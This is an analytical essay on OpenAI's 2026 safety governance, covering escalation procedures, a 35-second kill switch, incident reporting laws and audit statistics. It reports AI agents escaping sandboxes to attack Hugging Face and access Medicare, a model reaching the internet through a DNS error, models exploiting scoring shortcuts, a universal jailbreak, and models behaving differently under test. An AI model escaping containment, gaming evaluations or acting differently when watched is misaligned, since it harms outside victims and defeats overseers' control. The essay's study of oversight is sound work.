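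OpenAI called red-teaming "more durable" than drills, perhaps because a repaired safeguard stays repaired, while people forget what they practised or leave. But the results of red-teaming don't last either, because a repair can lose its value when a stronger model arrives, which is why testing has to be continuous.

### How staff responded to real alarms

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has introduced a rule that a drill could test directly. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

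The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on, where it should have been the night before the Challenger launch. It also gives observers a deadline to measure against. The red team could set off an alarm without telling the staff on duty that it was a test, and see whether they pause the work in time. That would combine red-teaming with a drill, and would cause half an hour of confusion and perhaps interrupt one experiment.

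A real alarm went off at OpenAI in September 2026, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. OpenAI said, according to The Tribune, that its monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards for successful behaviour. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after 11 days.

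OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today. In November, OpenAI said it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI's managers stopped valuable work several times in a few months, which is the best evidence that the company can do without drills. Those pauses were far more expensive than postponing an imaginary launch in a drill. OpenAI supplied most of the details itself, but nobody disputes the expense.

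However, the pressure in those months was unusual. Politicians and journalists were watching after a public scandal, so a manager who stopped a training run was protecting the company's reputation as well as the public. Few outsiders were watching when OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o. The pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI can stop right after a bad scare, but they are a poor guide to what it would do in a quiet year.

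OpenAI has also replayed the Hugging Face incident to test its improved monitoring. In the simulation, the system could have warned the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said it believed the warning would have given its responders time to step in. That seems likely, given how fast someone reacted in September. But as The Tribune describes it, the replay tested the monitoring system and not the responders. The company could test their reaction by sending the same warning to the staff on duty, without notice, and watching what they do for the next 30 hours.

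### An emergency OpenAI could have rehearsed

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two danger levels, high and critical. If a model had critical capabilities, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. It had not yet specified them, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level.

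On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it still described the update as still to come. It had paused a significant number of tasks involving Astra, but others continued because they met its new security requirements. OpenAI had started to define those requirements only after the Hugging Face incident a few weeks earlier.

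OpenAI may have handled this well, but a model reaching the critical level is about the most foreseeable emergency in the framework, and the stated purpose of the drills was to practise for foreseeable emergencies. If OpenAI's managers had spent a day on this scenario in 2025, they would have had to decide which projects to stop, who could restart them and on what evidence. Instead, they settled at least some of these questions during a real emergency, while expensive training runs waited.

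OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company that accepts that expense can also spare its executives for two days of drills a year, which is a small burden by comparison.

### The promised rewrite

In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* went further, reporting that the company was already rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023. The August post covers monitoring, security and alignment research at some length but does not mention drills.

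The rewrite does not appear to have come out by late November 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It wants to require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed and evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Writing one could usefully force managers to state their reasons before they go ahead, but it won't show whether they would change their minds if a tester contradicted the document the evening before a launch.

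OpenAI has more procedures to rehearse than it had in 2023. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes an incident response plan with rules for judging an incident's severity and which teams to notify. After a real incident, staff may conduct a retrospective "if needed". The framework does not commit OpenAI to practising the plan beforehand.

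## Fast-track processes for urgent safety issues

OpenAI dropped its safety drills in 2025 but kept the fast-track process, with almost the same wording. The 2023 framework's example of a forecast cyber risk shows how the company meant the process to work.

### A forecast of critical cyber risk, step by step

Once the Preparedness team expects a model in training to reach the critical level within six months, the case moves through five steps:

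1. **Trigger.** A forecast is enough. OpenAI had promised to act on models that it expected to reach critical, because some safeguards, such as tighter security, take a long time to build.
2. **Request.** The Preparedness team puts the forecast in its report and asks for the fast track.
3. **Review.** The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs the evidence. Its chair sends the case to OpenAI's leadership with proposed next steps and reasons, and copies in the board and the Preparedness team. The chair also talks to leadership directly about anything that cannot wait.
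4. **Decision.** The chief executive approves the halt, though work that makes the model safer may continue.
5. **Board visibility.** The directors receive the documents without having to ask for them.

Copying in the Preparedness team is a good precaution, since the people who raised the warning can see whether anyone softened it as it was passed up.

But this is an easy case for a fast track, because with six months available, a few days of discussion do little harm. Those days would matter enormously if the model were already attacking somebody's servers. OpenAI set no deadline and did not specify what happens to the training run before the chief executive decides. It also described pausing as the "last resort", so an SAG chair who asked for a halt on the first evening would go against the spirit of the document.

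### From "the Preparedness team" to "we"

Under OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, the Preparedness team could request the fast track. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we can request" it, without explaining who "we" are.

On a generous reading, OpenAI widened the right to everyone in the company. But the published text no longer explicitly gives testers that right, and it doesn't clearly require any team to use it. OpenAI's internal rules may settle both points.

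The vaguer wording has the advantage that it still works after a reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, the 2023 clause would now give the power to trigger the process to a team that no longer exists.

OpenAI also changed the kind of danger that qualifies. The 2023 clause covered a "severe risk" that develops rapidly. The 2025 clause covers a rapidly developing "risk of severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Read literally, this excludes a model that breaks into another company's systems and steals some data, unless someone argues that worse could follow. Someone probably should argue that, but debating definitions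 during an emergency could delay the response.

Both versions allow leadership to act without the SAG. This can be useful in an emergency, because the chief executive can halt a training run immediately without convening a committee, but he can also decide alone to let it continue. The board could reverse either decision only if the directors learned of it. The 2025 version gives this oversight to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

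OpenAI's promise to keep records has become narrower. In 2023, it promised to document reports and decisions in general. In 2025, it promised to document reports made to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the SAG's decisions and reasoning, which no longer clearly covers a decision leadership makes by bypassing the group. OpenAI loosened the SAG's role further in November 2026, when it wrote that the company's judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group.

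Any employee can also report a suspected violation of the framework under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate appropriately. This process suits a complaint about how managers handled a launch last month much better than a report that a model is misbehaving now, because the framework sets no timetable for the investigation and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule.

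### What a fast track has to settle

A person who discovers an emergency at 2 am needs to know what to do without interpreting a policy. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of rules specific enough for this.

| Question | OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rule that staff could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | "We" | Any employee or outside tester, without a manager's consent |
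| On what evidence? | A rapidly developing risk of severe harm | Any event on a fixed list, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment, or a reasonable suspicion of something as serious |
| Within what time? | "Urgently" | The SAG chair or a deputy replies within an hour, and leadership decides within 24 hours |
| What stops meanwhile? | Not specified | The affected training run or test, and any release of the model |
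| Who learns of it? | The SAG and leadership, while the board committee has "visibility" | The board committee on the same day, and any outside victim as soon as the company identifies one |
| What record remains? | Reports to the SAG, and its decisions and reasoning | The original warning, the time of each step, and the name and reasons of whoever decided |

A company's need for a strict deadline on safety decisions depends on whether the work stops in the meantime. If the work continues while managers deliberate, the people who want it to continue lose nothing by delay and can keep asking for more tests, so the company needs a strict deadline. If the work stops, the same people have every reason to get the evidence to a decision-maker quickly, and the company hardly needs a deadline.

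The standard of evidence should also depend on how disruptive the requested action would be. A request to stop one experiment for an hour should not require proof, but one engineer's unease is not enough to justify shutting down the whole research programme for a month.

### Stop-work authority

Some dangerous industries go beyond fast-track processes and let workers stop work themselves. Since 2013, US federal rules for offshore oil and gas operations have required companies to let everyone on site do this when they see an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

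A fast track lets a worried employee ask for a quicker decision, but the work normally continues until the decision arrives. An employee with stop-work authority can halt the work immediately, and managers then decide whether to resume it. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued against launching Challenger, would have needed stop-work authority, because his managers heard his warning promptly and overruled it. Even that might not have been enough, since they could have restarted the countdown.

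Similarly, OpenAI's rule for likely security breaches is to pause the model unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces the problem, so the model can keep running for an hour if both steps take the full time.

In November, OpenAI added a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each job an identification number, and when the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number is still valid. Once someone cancels the number, the job gets no more output. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request.

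If Control Room breaks down, Raj adds, the software rejects every request. This applies the logic of stop-work authority to a machine, since a fault halts the model instead of leaving it unsupervised. A technical failure could therefore also stop much of OpenAI's research. OpenAI already applied the rule to frontier research when it announced the system and planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

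The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction, so someone or something still has to decide to intervene, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In some cases the decision is now automatic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the model that monitors a training run can order a stop itself, and that work halts if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

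These tools handle one kind of emergency very well, but they don't help a tester who thinks a model due out next Tuesday is too dangerous to release, because no software detects a bad launch decision. She still needs the fast-track process, which doesn't define who "we" refers to or set a deadline.

### How soon a developer must tell the authorities

OpenAI's fast track moves a warning up inside the company. Three sets of rules govern when a developer has to tell somebody outside:

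- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
- New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, has a sliding scale for a first report. Signatories have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

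New York's limit for reporting is three days, compared with California's ordinary limit of 15. An earlier report could matter a good deal to a victim who does not yet know what caused the harm, but it will also contain more guesses. The EU code deals with this by calling for an early report and fuller ones later.

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices incidents immediately, and may never have to report. OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to report "within the required deadlines", but meeting them doesn't require a company to look for incidents.

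The definitions leave gaps too. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code has a similar gap. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code's deadlines did not cover that kind of event.

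These are also deadlines for reporting, not for stopping. A developer could tell all the right authorities on time while the model kept running.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | OpenAI's AI agents access a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
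| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that its Astra model has critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces pauses of its own |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the government about the Medicare access |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses training again |
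| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models |

The Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure of detection. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's legal complaint against OpenAI, as reported in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. OpenAI took another week to work out that the agents were its own, and by then the victim had already disclosed the attack publicly. The fast-track process could not help during that week because it starts only once someone knows that something is wrong.

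The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. If that is true, some people knew enough to raise the alarm, and escalation was also part of the problem. Neither the allegation nor the dates are enough to establish whether this happened.

Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it acted much more like an oil platform than like the company in its 2023 example. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. So somebody at OpenAI had the authority to stop a lot of work and was willing to use it. But the attack had already been over for a week, so the halt could only prevent future attacks.

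The harm was also far below the level at which OpenAI's fast track applies. SGGP reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for Hugging Face and its customers but much less severe than thousands of deaths. If OpenAI's staff had read the clause literally, they could have concluded that the company's worst known loss of control over its agents was not urgent enough for the fast track.

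**The Medicare case** took much longer to reach the people affected. OpenAI told the government 84 days after its agents had accessed the portal. The two dates do not show how long OpenAI took to notice the access, investigate it and decide whether to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, more investigators would shorten the second, and a fixed deadline would shorten only the third.

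The legal deadlines might not have helped. A fifteen-day deadline counted from 18 June would have ended on 3 July, but one that starts on discovery could have begun much later, and accessing a website without injuring anyone may not have been a reportable incident. This is a good reason for a fast track to include its own rule on telling victims, who can change passwords and look for stolen data only after learning that somebody got into their systems.

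The access also came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If staff had noticed and escalated it within a few days, OpenAI's leaders would have had about three weeks' warning that their agents were getting into other people's systems. That warning might not have prevented the July attack, since the two incidents may have had different technical causes. But a fast track that accepts only disasters would exclude smaller, earlier incidents like this one.

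There may be many such incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 to investigators but had made only 27 of them public. Many may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know what happened in the ones that weren't made public.

**The August pauses** came closest to OpenAI's 2023 example, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. In the example, everything except safety work stops, but OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

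Whether this kept OpenAI's promise depends on a technicality. The 2025 framework requires a halt for models with critical capabilities, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the August assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as critical. OpenAI made that classification on 1 September, 25 days later. In the meantime, it had to decide what to stop while the question was open, which its fast-track clause does not cover. It chose a partial halt based on a suspicion, which was more cautious than waiting for certainty but less cautious than stopping everything.

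OpenAI's August post about the pauses mentions neither the fast track nor the SAG. Perhaps somebody used the fast track and OpenAI saw no reason to say so, or perhaps the leaders acted on their own, as both versions of the framework allow. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the fast track has ever worked, even though OpenAI had several good occasions to use it in 2026.

OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, so the pauses must also have held up at least some of that research. In the 2023 example, safety work continues. That is harder to arrange when running the model at all is dangerous, because researchers usually have to run a model to study it.

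Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting a test makes sense when it can do damage outside the company, but the company learns less about its models in the meantime.

By **the September pause**, OpenAI had become much better at detection. A research model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because after July the system's designers had prepared specifically for a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment.

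IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model got only limited access to the internet. Managers who required proof of serious harm would never have approved the 11-day pause. OpenAI's managers evidently treated the small breach as evidence that the barrier between the models and the internet was unreliable. The Insider reported that OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet by the time training resumed. This was a sound response to a near miss, though it came two months after a much more damaging incident.

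### False alarms and delay

A company that stops work at every alarm will sometimes stop it for nothing. It wastes computing power, and a researcher who loses a week's results to a software glitch will be less patient next time. A company that waits for certainty may give a model days to do damage. One can compare the two dangers with a simple rule. Stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, *L* is the damage that stopping now would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping until someone has checked.

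Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 research jobs a week and one of them contains a real breach. The monitor catches 99% of breaches but also flags 1% of harmless jobs, or about 100 a week, so any given alarm has about a 1% chance of being genuine. If pausing one job for half an hour costs $5,000, it is worthwhile whenever a real breach would do more than $500,000 of damage in that time. A break-in at another company could easily exceed that, so the developer should pause the job even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

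The result changes if the only available response is to stop all frontier training for 11 days. If that halt cost, say, $100 million, the same 1% alarm would justify it only if the halt would prevent more than $10 billion of damage when the alarm is real. All of these figures are invented, but with any realistic ones, weak evidence can justify a small, short stop, while a large one needs better evidence.

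A developer should let almost anyone immediately stop a single job, and let automatic monitors do the same. The people in charge can then use the pause to find out whether they need a bigger one. If a company's only options are to carry on or stop everything, it will usually carry on, because nobody wants to be responsible for a $100 million mistake.

The formula leaves out how false alarms affect staff. People who answer 100 of them a week will start to dismiss them without looking, and may well dismiss the real one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes it harder to dismiss alarms this way, but tired people can quickly persuade themselves that an alarm is false. The best protection is a more accurate monitor. In the example, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless jobs would raise about ten false alarms a week, and roughly one alarm in 11 would be genuine.

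CIOL noted that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether the system is too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The number of false alerts would be of little use to an attacker, so OpenAI could reasonably publish it.

Stopping can also cause harm. Developers can halt a training run fairly safely, but customers may depend on a released model for their work, and some use it to defend their own networks. It may be better to withdraw the released model's dangerous function, or limit that function to trusted users, than to shut down the whole model.

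A developer needs to involve senior people within hours in expensive decisions like these. A monitor can stop a job in 35 seconds, but it can't weigh an 11-day halt against the risk of another breach. The fast track should take that decision to the chief executive and the board, so OpenAI ought to replace "urgently" with a number of hours.

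## What an independent audit checks and how sure it can be

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's alarms and pauses in 2026 comes from the company. An independent audit would let outsiders rely on someone else's judgement.

An audit has five parts. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests:

- **A claim or practice.** Here it is the failure rate, but it could equally be the company's procedure for urgent warnings.
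- **Criteria.** Someone has to settle which requests count as harmful, what counts as letting one through, and how sure the auditor must be.
- **Evidence.** The auditor tests the safeguards and examines things the public can't see, such as logs and release records.
- **An independent judge.** The auditor must be free to conclude that the claim is false.
- **A reported opinion.** The auditor tells the people who rely on the claim whether it holds, for what reasons and with what reservations.

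An audit opinion is not binding, so a company can receive a damning one and carry on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### How an audit differs from other outside checks

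| Activity | What the outsiders do | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | Measure something about a model or safeguard | "The model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks" |
| Red-teaming | Search for a way to make it fail | "We got past the filter after nine hours" |
| Certification | Decide whether something meets a standard, and issue a certificate | "This service meets the standard until next June" |
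| Incident investigation | Reconstruct something that went wrong | "The agents escaped through this flaw" |
| Audit | Compare a claim or practice with criteria | "The company's claim is accurate, except in one respect" |

An auditor may run evaluations and hire red-teamers, and a certifier may rely on an audit. But an evaluation alone leaves out the most important judgement. If a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, someone, usually the developer, still has to decide whether a model with that score is safe to release.

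The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add independence and supplement its expertise. A developer can get these benefits without letting anyone judge the company as a whole. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators had not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to tell whether the internal safeguards are good enough.

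The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not an audit either. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed beforehand (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Investigators start from a known failure, while auditors also have to look for failures that nobody has noticed. A good investigation might explain exactly how the agents got out in July without establishing whether others could later get out by a different route.

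### Rerunning the tests or reviewing them

The two methods that OpenAI named in its 2023 audit clause, reproducing its findings and reviewing its methodology, catch different errors:

| Error | Rerunning the test | Reviewing the method |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported the wrong number | Catches it | Misses it, unless the reviewer sees the raw results |
| The test was too easy, or the testers tried too little | Repeats the error | Catches it |
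| The software that marks the answers makes mistakes | Repeats them | Catches them if the reviewer marks a sample by hand |
| The model saw the answers during training | Repeats the inflated score | May catch it, if the reviewer can check the training data |
| The company ran the test five times and reported the most reassuring result | Often catches it | Misses it, unless the records show all five runs |
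| The company tested a different version from the one it released | Misses it if the company supplies the same version again | May catch it from the release records |
| The company never ran an important test | Misses it | Catches it only if the reviewer asks what is missing |

An evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how much human review can change a result. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the first estimate was about 13 hours, but that it fell to about six after human reviewers found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. An auditor who simply reran the tests with the same scoring would probably have got about 13 hours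 again and confirmed the wrong estimate.

Reruns also vary by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a developer reports 10 dangerous answers in 500 and the auditor gets 16, chance could easily explain the difference, but it is very unlikely to explain 40. The auditor should decide how large a difference matters before seeing the new result, since it is easy to explain a difference away afterwards.

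An auditor who uses both methods will catch most honest mistakes, but the company chooses which tests to run and which model to hand over, so a dishonest company can choose ones that mislead the auditor.

### Why the auditor should look at the company too

An audit that tests only a developer's public product can miss risks from its internal systems, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Even a flawless test of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have revealed nothing about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because those agents were taking an internal test. Research versions may have wider permissions than the public product, and the best-behaved version is usually the easiest to examine.

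They also warn of "configuration drift", in which a developer keeps the same model but changes the filters around it, connects it to a new tool or routes some users to another version. If the company relaxes a filter the week after the audit, the auditor's opinion no longer describes the system in use. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when software links many of its small, innocent-looking steps.

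They therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Governance covers who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and what the people who wrote the safety documents stood to gain. An auditor who only reran GPT-4o's tests in 2024 might have confirmed every result without learning that the launch date had determined how much time the testers had.

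*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody had suggested auditing whether the staff understand what they are building, and that even this broad proposal leaves it out. The omission matters more as AI systems do more of the research. A manager may follow the release procedure perfectly and still sign a document whose technical argument, perhaps written by a model, she couldn't explain.

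The case against such broad audits is that they measure less precisely. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results become less accurate as evaluators move from one model to a whole system, and then to several systems that interact. Interviews about a company's culture are even harder to score, and two auditors may form different impressions. But a rough measurement of the right system is more useful than a precise one that covers the wrong system, and an auditor can report how much confidence each finding deserves.

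### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not that the company is safer. An auditor could conclude at AAL-4, the highest level, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | How well the audit resists deception |
|---|---|---|---|
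| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an external interface, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Hardly at all, since auditors take the company's statements largely on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | It can expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them |
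| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | It can expose most concealment, if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | It can expose well-funded cheating, unless the cheats use a completely new method |

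How much a finding shows depends on the audit's assurance level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an external interface produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The model may still have that ability if it takes more skill to bring out, and the company may have another model that the auditor doesn't know about. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could add that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

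AAL-4 draws on arms control inspections, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The paper estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. It recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026. It also suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

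Some financial auditors would hesitate to call AAL-1 an audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such engagements don't meet the audit standards of some other fields, but they include AAL-1 because it is better than letting a company assess itself. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples of AAL-1.

The four levels are easy to communicate, but they combine features of an audit that can vary separately. An auditor might get deep access for only two weeks, or spend a year examining a model from the outside. Goyal and colleagues give a reason to treat these features separately. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deeply each could inspect the audited model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing capacity it had.

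When the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and more computing capacity helped most. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to spot when the developer passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In tests on four large language models, limited access of this kind gave most of the gain in detecting lies. The swapping experiment used 1,500 small models built for the purpose, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, it suggests that an auditor worried about cheating should negotiate for access before asking for more time.

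### Fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures

The auditor can test the developer's claim about its safeguards by sending harmful requests and counting how many get through, but deciding how many requests are enough is harder.

Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so the claim is just false. Each request then has a 0.999 chance of being stopped, and the chance that *n* independent requests all fail to get through is 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs a test that such a safeguard would pass no more than 5% of the time:

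0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* = 2,995, or about 3,000 requests without a failure. A hundred clean results would be weak evidence, because a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 would still handle all 100 correctly about 90% of the time.

If the auditor wants to allow one failure, the chance of exactly one has to go into the sum:

0.999ⁿ + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Now the auditor needs about 4,700 requests (4,742, to be exact), and about 6,300 to allow two failures.

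The larger tests are fairer to a good developer. A safeguard that fails 1 time in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the company claimed, would still fail the test of 2,995 requests about 26% of the time by chance. It would fail the larger test, which allows one failure, about 8% of the time.

The auditor has to choose between these tests in advance. Otherwise, an auditor who sees one failure in the first 2,995 requests will be tempted to continue to 4,742 and pass the company if there are no more failures. A safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 would then have a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

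"95% confidence" means that a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand. Even if the claim is true, a safeguard that just met the standard could let through almost 1,000 harmful requests a day if users sent a million.

### When 3,000 clean results prove little

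These calculations assume that the auditor's requests are independent of one another, that they resemble those the safeguard will face, and that the system responds to the auditor as it would to anyone else. These assumptions are much harder to check than the arithmetic.

**The sample may be unrepresentative.** Suppose skilled attackers send 1% of all harmful requests and succeed with one in five, while everyone else's are all blocked. Overall, 2 in 1,000 harmful requests succeed, twice the rate the developer claims. An auditor whose sample leaves out the skilled attackers will see none succeed. A representative sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 requests from skilled attackers, and about six of those would succeed.

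A representative sample is hard to draw. The company's log of requests that its filters flagged as harmful leaves out the ones the filters missed, which are the failures the auditor is looking for. The auditor therefore also has to search the unflagged traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

If the auditor writes the requests from scratch instead, the test may include fewer independent trials than it appears to. Suppose the auditor thinks of 30 requests and rewords each 100 times. If the safeguard treats all versions of a request alike, the auditor has run only 30 trials. Even with no failures, that can rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 10.

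An average also counts all failures equally, though helping someone make a pathogen is far worse than helping someone write an abusive message. An auditor who wants the same confidence about each of 20 kinds of harm needs about 3,000 requests for each, or 60,000 in all. The auditor will probably use another model to judge the answers. If that model detects only half of the failures, 3,000 clean results support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated marking against human judgements on a representative sample.

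**Attackers adapt.** A test with a fixed list of requests measures how often a safeguard fails by chance, but attackers try to make it fail. Someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then repeat whatever worked.

Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute found such a method for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls it a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works for many requests, and it worked across the malicious cyber requests that the company had supplied for the test. The institute's experts then built software that applied the pattern automatically at each step, so the old failure rate hardly matters for an attacker who has that software.

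OpenAI advises that "Safeguard testing should match the adversary." To test a claim about expert attackers, the auditor should hire experts, give them a realistic budget, and report how long they took and how many requests their method unlocked. Nobody can calculate the chance that a better team would have succeeded, so this result has no precise confidence level, but it is more relevant to the danger than a percentage score on a fixed list of tests.

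**The model may detect the test.** If a model refuses every harmful request when it recognises a test, but not otherwise, sending more requests, even three million, will show the auditor only how it behaves in tests.

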